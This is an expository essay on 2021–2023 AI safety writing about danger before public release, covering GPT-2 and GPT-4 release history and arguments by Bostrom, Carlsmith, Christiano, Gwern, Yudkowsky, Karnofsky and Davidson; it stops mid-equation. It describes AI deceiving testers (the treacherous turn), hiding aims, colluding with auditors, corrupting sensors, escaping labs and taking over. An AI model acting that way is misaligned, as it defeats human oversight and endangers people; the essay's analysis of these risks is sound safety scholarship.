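# Early AI safety writing on danger before public release, 2021 to 2023

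## Development, internal use and public release

AI safety is the field of research that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse, or systems that pursue their own aims. Between 2021 and 2023, several writers in the field, including Ajeya Cotra, Holden Karnofsky, Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris, discussed the possibility that an advanced AI system might do great damage while the company that built it was still its only user. Researchers now call this problem internal deployment. The early texts had no settled name for it, and some of the writers used "deployment" to mean something else or expected the first harm to come from elsewhere. Readers of these texts need to know how a company makes a language model, who can use the model at each stage, and when the company decides that it is safe enough.

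### From training to release

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that uses them to turn one piece of text into more text. The developer finds the weights by training. In pre-training, the first and most expensive phase, the model predicts the next word of a document and the training program slightly adjusts the weights to make the right word more likely, repeating this process an enormous number of times. In 2019 OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on 8 million web pages.

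Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model, and the developer cannot take the copy back. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service and planned to release the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a study of how companies publish such systems.

Pre-training produces a base model, which may respond to a question in ways far from what the person asking wanted. Fine-tuning with human feedback narrows the range of responses. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the procedure for GPT-4, the successor to the model behind the original ChatGPT. People write examples of good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. People then rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt from best to worst. A second model, the reward model, learns to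 predict those rankings, and further training adjusts GPT-4's weights to favour answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI steered the result by telling its contractors what to reward, such as refusing certain kinds of request.

A model has most of its ability before fine-tuning. On the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tried, the base model and the fine-tuned model did equally well on average. A developer can therefore have an internal model that is about as knowledgeable as the eventual product but has not yet been trained to refuse any requests.

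Fine-tuning is also the main practical tool for alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue what its developers intend. A system is misaligned if it pursues aims they did not intend. Fine-tuning can leave a system misaligned because the reward model measures what human raters prefer, which may differ from what they would want if they saw everything. The worst outcome considered in the safety literature is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will.

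During training, developers automatically test and score intermediate versions of a model. They also ask people to attack the model to see what harmful output they can get from it, a practice known as red teaming. OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts to red-team GPT-4 and used their findings to train the model further.

A developer's staff may already be using a model in their work before the company has finished making it. OpenAI wrote on its launch page for GPT-4 that it had been using the model internally for support, sales, content moderation and programming, and to help people evaluate the output of AI systems. OpenAI also used GPT-4 to fine-tune GPT-4 itself. It gave a copy of the model a written set of rules, asked it to judge whether an answer was a proper refusal, and used the verdict as an extra reward in training. OpenAI wrote on a separate product page that GPT-4 had also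 helped to create data for fine-tuning.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines this stage, internal deployment, as making an AI system available "for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". The definition depends on who can use the system, not on what they use it for or how long the arrangement lasts. "Exclusively" is hard to apply in some cases, such as GPT-4, which outside experts could use long before the public could. A sensible reading still counts a system as internally deployed when invited testers have access, since they examine it on the developer's behalf, but not when customers or the public do.

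Public release ends the developer's exclusive use of a model. The developer can offer the model through a product such as a chatbot, provide an interface through which other companies' programs send it requests (an API), or publish the weights for anyone to download. With a chatbot or an API, the developer keeps the weights and can still watch for abuse or withdraw the service.

### Release as the point of decision

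For most of this history, developers and their critics treated release as the point by which they had to settle whether a model was safe. GPT-2 set the pattern in February 2019, when OpenAI announced it in *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019). The company withheld the full weights, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages in bulk. It released a much smaller version, about 8% of the full size according to MIT Technology Review.

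In May OpenAI named this policy "staged release". It would publish progressively larger versions, so that people could study each one and watch its effects before the next came out. That month it released a version with 345 million parameters (weights) and shared the two largest versions with selected partners in AI and security research. OpenAI considered, among other things, how easily different users could get coherent text out of each size, how soon others would build something similar, and what evidence there was of use "in the wild". By August it had released a version with 774 million parameters, and it planned to publish the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million version gave it reason to change course. It published the full model in November, nine months after the announcement.

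OpenAI called the policy an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It also knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, so withholding the model would do little more than gain time. The decision set off a debate over whether such caution about publication was warranted. Every harm on OpenAI's list required someone outside the company to have the model and intend to misuse it, and the announcement did not treat keeping the full model on OpenAI's own computers as a hazard. That was surely correct for GPT-2, which sometimes wrote about fires burning under water and produced reasonable text only about half the time even on familiar subjects.

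Proposals for stricter oversight also focused on public release. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long report on large general-purpose models, recommended that independent auditors examine a model during its staged release. A neutral "staged release board" might choose who received early access, so that auditors could publish unflattering results without fear of losing it. This would have been a real check on the developer, but only after the developer had decided to release the model. It would not have applied to a model that a company kept to itself.

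Delaying a model's release is the cautious choice when the danger lies with outside users, but it protects nobody from danger that lies in the developer's own use. Delay may also lengthen the period in which only the developer has the model and outsiders know little about it. The debate over GPT-2 had no need to consider this problem.

### The seven months of GPT-4

By 2023, months could pass between the end of a model's training and its public release. OpenAI said that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and released it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI* (2023), a survey of research on ChatGPT, gives the same release date. Fortune (2023) reported on 15 March that the model was available to paying ChatGPT subscribers and to businesses that bought access through the API.

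OpenAI's other figures are consistent with this. The technical report describes six months of safety research, risk assessment and revision before the launch, and some testing of earlier versions before those six months. In a statement on its approach to safety the following month, OpenAI said the work between the end of training and public release took "more than 6 months".

"Finished training" most likely refers to pre-training, however, since OpenAI went on retraining the model in response to what testers found. The released version could take in more text at once, and in some cases solved problems better, than the versions that an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, had examined for signs of dangerous autonomy. Between August and March, OpenAI had a succession of versions, and the earlier ones were more likely to comply with harmful requests. It carried out its internal adversarial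 testing of the launch version on 10 March, four days before the release, having tested similar versions in the preceding months.

OpenAI employees used GPT-4 in their jobs before its public release, but it is uncertain for how long. Stix and colleagues state that the model was available internally for six months. They may well be right, since researchers had to run the model to test and tune it. But in OpenAI's documents, the six months refers to time spent on safety work. The launch page lists employees' uses of the model in sales, support and programming but gives no start dates for them.

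OpenAI described its precautions as steps tied to release. In its statement on safety, it said that it tests rigorously "prior to releasing any new system". According to the technical report, OpenAI also asked skilled forecasters how the timing and publicity of GPT-4's launch might affect a race between AI companies, and they predicted that a further delay of six months would reduce the pressure. The concern was serious, but OpenAI was again considering changes to the release. It argued against waiting indefinitely because a developer can learn only so much in a laboratory and real use exposes problems that testers miss. That argument is strong for misuse, since ordinary users find new tricks every day, but weaker for a danger that would appear first on the developer's own machines.

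### Good and Bostrom

The idea that danger could begin in the laboratory is much older than language models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His reasoning applies even if the machine is never released, because someone only needs to set it to work designing machines, and its builders are the people most likely to do that.

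The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea into a sequence of stages in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace set them out in *Superintelligence 8*, her notes for an online reading group. Researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes more and more useful for improving itself. At some point it does most of the improving, and its abilities grow explosively. It then prepares in secret by forming a long-term plan, pretending to be well disposed and, if necessary, escaping human control. It acts openly only in the last stage, when the outcome is already decided and no one outside the project has used the system.

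Bostrom also explained why tests might not reveal the danger. A sufficiently clever AI with unwanted aims would see that behaving well in a sealed test environment was the way to be let out. It would behave well until it was strong enough to stop, a change he named the "treacherous turn". The difficulty with this argument is that if good and bad systems behave alike under test, testers learn little from a clean result, and it becomes hard to say what evidence could ever reassure them.

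The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to an earlier step in the argument, Bostrom's assumption that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. Davis wrote that the long growth of brains before human beings appeared had brought no such gain, and that a supercomputer might be to a person what an elephant is to a mouse, more intelligent but not correspondingly more powerful. His objection applies most strongly to harm inside a laboratory, because a system without customers has fewer ways to affect anything. If Davis is right, a good deal depends on which computers and accounts the developer connects the system to and how much money it gives the system.

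### What "deployment" can mean

The safety literature often uses "deployment" both for letting a system out of its test environment and for putting it on sale. In the widest sense, a system is deployed when anyone allows it to act on the world outside training and testing. An AI that manages its developer's computers is deployed in this sense, even if no outsider has heard of it. A narrower sense covers use by the developer, which is internal deployment as Apollo Research defines it. In the commercial sense, a system is deployed when the developer sells or releases it. OpenAI's technical report uses the commercial sense when it calls the launch of GPT-4 "today's deployment", although OpenAI's staff had already been using the model. The meaning is not settled in law either, since many American and European texts on AI use "deploy" in a way that could be read to include more than release.

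The claim that "the danger begins at deployment" can support different policies, depending on what "deployment" means. If it means public release, a company may use its model freely in-house as long as it tests the model thoroughly before launch. If it means any action on the world, the company has to test the model before an employee first gives it a real task. Under any definition, some harms would come before deployment, such as a system breaking out of its test environment during training.

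The texts of 2021 to 2023, whatever terms they use, can be compared by where the first serious harm occurs and whether it requires an outside user. OpenAI thought the harm from GPT-2 would occur on the internet and require an outside user. In Bostrom's story, the decisive events take place within the project, without an outside user. Harm before release can still involve an outside user, such as a thief who copies an unreleased model's weights. A misaligned system might also be on sale for years before it did anything terrible, with its customers playing no part in what it did. The first serious harm may be less visible than later ones. A scenario may end with AI systems in command of armies but place the decisive loss much earlier, when a model copied itself off its developer's machines and nobody could switch it off any longer.

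## Carlsmith, Christiano, Gwern and Yudkowsky on whether harm begins at deployment or in training

Careful testing before a model is deployed can prevent a disaster that would have begun afterwards. It gives no protection if the disaster can begin during training, and running the tests may even trigger it. Writers on AI safety disagreed in 2021 and 2022 about which of these dangers to expect. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made a detailed case that harm could follow deployment.

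### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. He asked how likely it was that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He divided the question into six premises and gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, so that readers who disagreed could say where.

Carlsmith had in mind systems that combine three properties. They outperform the best humans at some task that brings real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also understand the world well enough to predict what would happen if they gained power over people, or if people switched them off. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, plans its moves but lacks the third property because its model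 of the world covers only the board. Carlsmith deliberately chose a weaker standard than "superintelligence", and some systems that meet it might not be very threatening.

Carlsmith thinks misaligned AI systems could be dangerous because power helps with almost any objective, so they would have a reason to gain power and to stop people from taking it back. He contrasts this with contamination from a damaged nuclear plant, which is hard to clean up but does not resist the people cleaning it.

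| Premise (each assumes the ones above it) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total | 65% | 14% |
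| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The product, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, is about 5%. In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith based the 65% partly on forecasts made at Open Philanthropy. Ajeya Cotra's model gave a better than 65% chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive by 2070. The second premise is uncertain because many valuable tasks, such as translation, do not seem to need a system that plans and understands power. On the third, Carlsmith expects alignment to be hard because developers select systems by their behaviour without understanding how they work inside, and because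 a system with the wrong objectives might undermine the tests. He is more hopeful about the fifth and thinks people may well correct the problem in time. A system seeking power would need computers, money and often human labour, would have to avoid notice, and would face opponents with AI of their own.

Carlsmith also warned readers not to rely on his numbers. People find it hard to imagine what they would believe if all the earlier premises had come true, so they may treat the premises as less connected than they are. Splitting an argument into more steps also tends to lower the overall probability. Finally, the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. This last caution matters most for harm in the laboratory, because the second, third and fourth premises all concern systems that someone deploys or is tempted to deploy. If every developer resisted that temptation, Carlsmith's argument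 would no longer hold, but a system might still escape.

### What counts as deployment

Carlsmith defines deployment as the point at which a system moves from development and testing into a position of real-world influence. Influence through people counts, so a system that only gives advice is deployed once people follow its instructions. He admits that the change can be gradual, and harder to date if the system keeps learning while in use, but he treats it as a single moment for simplicity.

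This definition is close to the widest sense of the word, and it probably covers a model that a company's own engineers use to design their next one. Yet Carlsmith compares deployment to a product's launch, and his example of gradual deployment is GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an interface it controlled, first to a few people and later to others. His discussion of timing has no separate category for use by staff alone, so a reader could take him to include internal deployment or to be thinking only of customers.

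Carlsmith would rather see failures before deployment than after it, because developers watch a system more closely in the laboratory and it can do less harm there. He expects testers to try to provoke bad behaviour on purpose. A system attempting Bostrom's treacherous turn would behave well in such tests, and Carlsmith adds that the developer makes this easier if deployment gives the system real influence that it lacked in training, because a sophisticated system may notice the difference. A system can also behave well in testing without any deceit and go wrong later in situations that nobody tested.

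Carlsmith allows that a system might break out of its training environment, or gain influence in some other way, without anyone having decided to let it. He calls this "unintentional deployment". Such an escape therefore falls under his fourth premise, which is about deployed systems, but it doesn't depend on the incentives to deploy in his second premise or the attractive appearance in his third. Even a developer who cared nothing for profit could lose a system this way. Carlsmith thinks this might happen but considers deliberate deployment the key risk, and readers can't tell from his 5% estimate how much of the danger he assigned to escapes.

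### Why a developer would deploy a dangerous system

Developers have good reasons not to sell systems that misbehave. Carlsmith argues that if household robots kept killing people's cats, companies would struggle to sell the robots, so few cats would die. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner led to about $20 billion in direct costs. A large enough AI failure could also kill the people who approved the system, along with their families.

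A developer might still deploy such a system without knowing it was dangerous. The systems that worry Carlsmith most are useful and do what people ask in every test, either because they are hiding something or because the tests never reach the situations in which they would seek power. The better a system performs, the harder it is to leave unused. He imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees cleverer than people and keeping them in a laboratory, where the chimpanzees design vaccines and business strategies in return for food and entertainment. In the next pandemic, even people who suspected that the chimpanzees would seize power if they got the chance would feel great pressure to put them to work.

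Other developers might go ahead despite their suspicions. They might expect to profit before anything went wrong, believe that any failure would be small and easy to contain, or fear that a less careful competitor would deploy first. Carlsmith compares the problem to climate change, because a developer keeps the profit from a risky deployment while everyone shares the risk. As more companies become able to build such systems, the chance grows that at least one of them is reckless or overconfident. Drug companies also compete to be first, but they have not raced to abandon safety, perhaps because of regulation and legal liability. Carlsmith accepts that the outcome for AI depends on the industry's actual rules and incentives, which an abstract model of competition cannot supply.

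Most of these temptations also apply to in-house use. A model that speeds up a company's research helps the company keep up with competitors whether or not anyone can buy the model. The restraints are weaker, though, because customers cannot complain about a model they have never used and regulators may not know it exists.

### Christiano's story of an automated economy

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, described how people might lose control after deployment. He did not offer the story as a forecast. In it, alignment is somewhat harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected.

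In the story, AI systems take over factories, warehouses, shipping and construction. They also manage investments, help armies choose weapons and design new AI systems. At first, people understand what is going on. Later they can no longer tell why one factory design is better than another, so they judge by results. Products sell, account balances rise, and cities stay safe in war games.

Some early failures are easy to see. An automated financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report fake revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city after corrupting the communications that would have revealed the loss. People respond sensibly, penalising the systems when a fraud comes to light and adding more auditors, cameras and satellites. But this teaches the systems to make sure that no trouble is reported, which they can do without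 preventing the trouble.

In Christiano's scenario, many people are frightened, but no country can stop alone without falling behind its rivals. Eventually the mechanisms for detecting problems fail without leaving a trace in the records. AI systems disable or seize the sensors and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Looking back, the experts cannot identify a sudden event they could have prevented.

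The decisive loss in Christiano's story comes very late, and no single company's private model causes it. AI systems help design other AI systems early on, but this work plays no special part in the disaster. Christiano thought failure would usually come somewhat earlier if the systems instead had hidden aims of their own and behaved well only to gain power. Such systems would not need to corrupt every sensor, only to stop people from taking back the resources they controlled. He set the story in a world that takes about three years to go from slightly strange to unrecognisable. He guessed that the real figure was between three and thirty years, and found the story much scarier if the change was faster.

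In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano gave some reasons why people might lose track of such a world. AI systems would have seen far more data about their own field than any person could, and they would think quickly and exist in large numbers. At present, anyone who wants to apply AI to a new field often has to understand that field quite well. If AI takes over the job of applying AI to new fields, people will have less need to understand them.

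Christiano told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, that the danger of failing to align AI made the future about 10% or 20% worse in expectation. This figure includes the chance that alignment succeeds. He thought the loss would be close to total if alignment failed as badly as possible. Carlsmith's 5% is the probability of a catastrophe by 2070, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

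### Gwern's runaway experiment

Nobody decides to deploy the AI in Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022). Gwern, an independent technology writer, wanted to help readers imagine a "hard takeoff", a very fast rise from modest to overwhelming ability, using only types of neural network and effects of scale already known to researchers.

The story opens at MoogleBook, a fictional technology company. A reviewer has asked for error bars in a researcher's paper, so the researcher reruns an experiment in which a program searches automatically for better ways for machines to learn. During the run, the model's ability jumps. It begins to pursue a goal of its own, copies itself beyond the experiment and then takes over the world. Gwern first calls the model by its technical name, HQU, and gradually switches to Clippy, after the cartoon paperclip that gave advice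 in old Microsoft software.

The researcher never has to weigh profit against risk. As far as he knows, he is repeating a routine experiment to satisfy a reviewer. Carlsmith called this sort of case unintentional deployment, and a policy that required tests before release would not have prevented it.

Gwern's story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* links to many research papers, and readers disagreed in the comments about how much the papers supported it. One who had read many of them still could not work out how the fictional system fitted together. Another, LGS, objected to Gwern's citing MuZero, a program that plays Go and other games, as a network that learns to search through possible moves internally, because MuZero's designers had built the search into the program. A third, nostalgebraist, replied that MuZero's network learns to predict the result of that search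 and so might come to do some searching of its own. LGS wanted evidence that it had. The dispute matters because the plot requires a network to acquire abilities that nobody designed.

The sudden jump in Gwern's story also happens in a world that has not prepared for it, and the story is much less frightening if smaller jumps have come before. In the discussion of *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The Narrative*, a reply to Gwern, one commenter found it somewhat implausible that a single engineer would train the decisive model, even on a large company's computers, when few specialised models of similar size existed. The commenter agreed that a model trained only to find security flaws would do so better than a general model as large as Clippy, the AI in Gwern's story. If so, defenders with such models might have fixed the weaknesses before Clippy could use them.

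### Yudkowsky and the first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argued that the real world would be about as unprepared as the fictional world in Gwern's story. Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the alignment problem for many years. His essay is a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone. He would count a powerful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people as a success, and he thought that developers were not on course to produce even that.

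Several items on the list explain why the first sufficiently capable system would immediately endanger its makers. Ability need not level off near the human level. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, surpassed everything people had learned about Go after about a day of playing against itself. A clever enough system would also need little contact with the world to become powerful. It might persuade or pay people to help it, break into other computers, or invent technology that made it independent of human industry. Yudkowsky thought a system much smarter than people could probably find a way out through anyone who read its output. Sealing a system off would work only while it was fairly weak, because the people guarding it can be fooled.

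More training would not solve the problem at that stage. If an action kills the people who judge the system's behaviour, or deceives them into approving it, they will not correct the system. The developer therefore has to instil good behaviour while the system is too weak to do serious harm, and then rely on that behaviour to last as the system grows stronger. Yudkowsky doubted that it would last, because some faults would appear only in a dangerous system. For example, a system has no reason to seriously consider overthrowing its makers until it has a real chance of success. He expected fast gains in ability to bring out many such faults at about the same time.

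Developers can learn from mistakes with weak systems, but nobody would survive to learn from a fatal mistake with a strong one. Yudkowsky called the first use of a dangerously capable system the "first critical try", and he thought most of the danger lay there. Engineers usually get a new technology right only after many failures, and he thought alignment would also be solvable with a hundred years and unlimited attempts.

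Yudkowsky did not think a cautious developer could escape the problem by leaving its system switched off. He estimated that five other groups would be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. The leading developer would therefore have to use its AGI for a "pivotal act", one powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a fatal AGI. His example was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. He said he did not advocate this and used it only to show roughly how much power the task would take.

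For Yudkowsky, the danger begins when a system runs at a dangerous level of ability, whether in training, in a test or at work. *AGI Ruin* counts as dangerous both a system that breaks into the internet without permission and one whose makers have authorised it to do a dangerous job. A pivotal act would be a clear case of internal deployment, because the developer would use its own AGI for its own purposes while rivals were still catching up. Yudkowsky therefore came closer to the later concern about internal deployment than his discussion of training suggests, though he was not much interested in who was allowed to use the system.

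His argument is hard to test for the same reason as Bostrom's, but he allowed that researchers could usefully try to produce the later faults early, in weak systems, and learn to fix them there. He doubted that they would foresee all the faults that mattered, or that fixes found in weak systems would still work in strong ones.

### Christiano's reply

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) agreed with Yudkowsky that AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity, that this may look like a sudden coup, and that there may be no agreed warning beforehand. He also agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. He thought that very powerful misaligned systems running in a single server farm would leave humanity with very little chance of keeping control.

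He believed that a coup could happen before AI ran the whole economy or commanded armies of robots. He wrote that giving AI such robots might speed up a coup, but by less than a year compared with a world in which AI worked only in research and development. His reply shows that he also saw danger before AI had spread everywhere, though his story from the year before could easily suggest otherwise.

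Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about what people can learn before the first critical try. He said Yudkowsky kept moving between two claims, that people must get the critical try right and that they can learn nothing useful beforehand. Christiano accepted only the first. He argued that researchers can build and study small models of alignment failures, including failures in which a system pretends to be aligned. If they solved deception, they could then study the faults it had been hiding.

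Christiano expected AI to improve gradually. It would get better at improving AI by doing research, as human researchers do, and he saw no threshold at which a system would suddenly become able to improve itself. Before any system could overpower humanity with an astonishing invention, slightly weaker systems would have killed people by more ordinary means or transformed science and technology. Those weaker systems could also have helped with alignment research. Developers would keep training their systems as ability grew, so there would be no single leap from safe training to dangerous use.

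Christiano also argued that a system would be unlikely to hide its ability until it was ready to attack. Developers reward impressive work, so a system that held back would score badly, and training would tend to replace it with one that did not. This is a good argument against hidden ability but a weaker one against hidden aims, since a misaligned system can do excellent work for as long as that keeps it running. Christiano conceded this, agreeing that beyond some level of ability, systems with very different motives would all behave well in training because doing so preserves their influence.

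Christiano stated most of his disagreements without arguing for them, as he acknowledged, and he later withdrew one claim. He had suggested that AI would make human contributions to alignment research obsolete well before it understood most of the world better than people do. When a commenter doubted this, he agreed that he had been wrong, though he still expected AI to contribute a great deal. The correction makes his position slightly less reassuring, because people would still have to do part of the alignment research themselves while AI was changing quickly.

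A comment under *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, a later essay on the exchange, argues that gradual progress might still end in a jump. If developers found a way for AI to produce much better training data for itself, as game-playing programs do by playing against themselves, a system might quickly go from doing research unaided to far surpassing human researchers. The earlier gradual progress would not help people stop at that point.

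Carlsmith thought it plausible that weaker systems would lie, break out of test environments or take resources without permission, and that this ought to alarm people. He gave three reasons why such warnings might not be enough. First, people may recognise a problem but fail to solve it, or correct only the behaviour they can see. A system that developers punish for lying may learn to avoid only the lies they would catch. Second, more capable systems may make fewer visible mistakes because they are better at predicting what people will notice, so a decline in incidents could be mistaken for progress. Third, some developers may see the warnings and carry on. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about global warming in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse in 2021. The gradual progress Christiano expected would give people time to respond,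 but they might not use it.

### What harm before deployment requires

Some of Carlsmith's premises must hold even if the harm comes before anyone chooses to deploy the system. Someone must be able to build a dangerous system and want to build it. Alignment must fail, and the system must have aims for which power outside the laboratory would be useful. A system that aims only to finish its current task has much less reason to leave. The incentives to deploy, which take up much of his report, are not necessary for this kind of harm.

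For harm to begin before deployment, the system has to become dangerous while the developer is still training or testing it. This would happen with a sudden jump in capability like the one Gwern described. It could also happen with gradual progress if the newest model in the laboratory were far enough ahead of the models in public use. Christiano expected the world to become unrecognisable within years, rather than decades, of AI first having a large effect on it, with a real chance that it would take months. If the change took twenty years, a model that its developer held back for seven months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, would probably be only slightly stronger than its released predecessors. If it took one year, the same delay would cover more than half of that period.

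The system also needs some way to affect the outside world, and the developer has to miss what it is doing or act too late. In Carlsmith's examples, a laboratory that notices a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut it down, but a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers may be very hard to remove. A system that escapes still has to overcome everyone who tries to stop it. Yudkowsky thought a sufficiently intelligent system would get past all these obstacles. Carlsmith and Christiano thought it was more likely to fail at each one, largely because they expected defenders to have capable AI too.

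It would be a mistake to give each condition a modest probability and multiply them as if they were independent, because a system clever enough to deceive its testers is also more likely to escape and to survive afterwards. Carlsmith's warning about connected premises applies more strongly here than in his own argument, since all of these conditions depend on the same system's ability.

If a company gives its model real work before selling it, someone has chosen to do so, and the model is deployed by Carlsmith's definition. The model can then cause harm before public release without breaking out, because the developer has already given it computers to run on, tasks that matter and people who act on its answers.

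## Karnofsky and Davidson on AI that automates research

A company can use an unreleased model for AI research to help produce a better model, which can then do more research. Holden Karnofsky and Tom Davidson, who both worked at Open Philanthropy, developed this idea between 2021 and 2023. They expected AI to change the world most when it took over discovery and invention, because progress might then become very fast. Much of the research that improves AI happens inside the companies that build it, so their arguments are relevant to internal deployment even where Karnofsky and Davidson do not mention it.

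### PASTA

Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, described AI that could do essentially all the human work needed to advance science and technology, which he called PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement"). PASTA could be one system or many working together. In his "Most Important Century" series, which includes this post, he argued that PASTA would more likely than not be developed before 2100. He used the idea partly to avoid debates about artificial general intelligence, since he thought AI that could do research but little else would be enough to transform the world.

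Karnofsky first imagined training PASTA as a game in which the AI would make moves such as downloading papers, taking notes and designing experiments, and a panel of people would score it on how much it sped up science. He thought this wildly impractical and expected developers to divide the work. They might train some systems to write papers or criticise blueprints and others to manage them. Judge systems could learn to recognise original ideas and errors and then help train the writers. A system might also acquire general skills through extensive trial and error and then learn a science from textbooks, as a student does.

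Karnofsky expected an explosion in research because AI could remove the shortage of human researchers. Computers already helped with innovation in 2021, but they could not do every part of it, so the number of researchers limited the pace. PASTA systems could copy themselves, including for short jobs, and run at different speeds. Some of their ideas would be ways to make more or better PASTA systems, which would then produce more ideas. The systems might also edit themselves and set off the intelligence explosion that Good had described, but Karnofsky did not think his argument needed this. Systems only as good as people at making more PASTA systems could produce the same explosive growth if there were enough of them.

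Karnofsky also thought that PASTA might have aims its makers did not understand. A system that earned approval whenever it gained control of more electricity might come to pursue electricity as an end in itself, and people might not notice the difference until the system was powerful. Such systems might then act against people, and people might also use the new technology against each other, but neither danger depends on customers having access to the AI.

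But Karnofsky expected PASTA to emerge from many AI systems, each with its own source of revenue, rather than be built in private by one company. These systems would take on more and more tasks until together they could do everything that research had required of people, so much of PASTA would be on sale before it was complete. The argument for internal use needs the further step that a company with the best model has a strong reason to use it for AI research, which can directly produce more AI researchers, while medical research may save lives without producing any. Cotra later took this step by placing a PASTA-like system inside a single company.

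Karnofsky's definition also does not determine how much faster research would go. AI could take over every human task in a laboratory and still have to wait for cells to grow or a long training run to finish.

### Davidson's three years

Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, tried to estimate how long such a change would take. He asked whether human-level AI would appear suddenly or whether AI that was nearly as capable would exist many years earlier. He drew on Cotra's Bio Anchors forecasting model and assumed that AI becomes more capable continuously as developers use more computing power (compute) for training and find better algorithms.

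Davidson's model combines these two inputs into "effective compute". An algorithm that needs half as much computing power to train an equally good model counts as a doubling of effective compute. Growth in effective compute depends on how much companies spend on training, how much computing power a dollar buys, and how efficient the algorithms are. Davidson's model assigns each task in the economy an amount of effective compute at which AI can do it, and AI can do some tasks much earlier than others.

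AI can speed up its own development long before it can replace a researcher. AI that can do some of the work of designing chips and algorithms makes that work faster, which increases effective compute and allows AI to do more tasks. AI's success also attracts investment, which pays for larger training runs.

Partial automation has a small effect at first. Suppose, as a simplification, that a research project consists of ten equally long tasks and that AI can do two of them instantly and for free. If the staff can move freely to the other eight, they finish in 80% of the time, and research goes 1.25 times as fast. With five tasks automated, it goes twice as fast, and with nine, ten times as fast. Automating the last few tasks adds the most speed, so people who had seen only modest help from AI might be badly prepared for the much larger speedup that followed.

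Davidson's central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expected AI to far surpass people within another year. His model has no sudden jump like the one in Gwern's story, but three years would leave companies and governments little time to notice a problem, agree on a response and carry it out.

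The estimate depends on how much more effective compute the hardest tasks need than the easiest 20%. Suppose the hardest tasks need 10,000 times as much. If training compute grows fourfold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and closing the gap takes about 3.7 years. If help from AI doubles the speed of algorithmic progress, efficiency grows ninefold a year, and the gap closes in about 2.6 years. This calculation is much cruder than Davidson's, but it shows why doubling the pace of one kind of research need not halve the total time.

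Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, programmed the model and ran its simulations. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets visitors change the inputs and see how the forecast changes. This makes the assumptions easy to inspect but does not show which values are right. Trent Kannegieter showed Davidson a review with five arguments for longer median timelines, and Davidson encouraged him to publish it. Longer timelines would give people more time to prepare but would not by themselves slow the final stage.

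### A simplified feedback equation

Progress does not necessarily speed up when AI improves AI. Better software may allow more research, but each further improvement may also take more research to find. The following simplified example, which is not Davidson's model, isolates these two effects.

Let *S* be the quality of AI software and *R* the total amount of research done so far, with *S* = *R*^*r*. The number *r* is how many times software quality doubles when total research doubles. Suppose also that AI does all the research, at a rate proportional to *S*.

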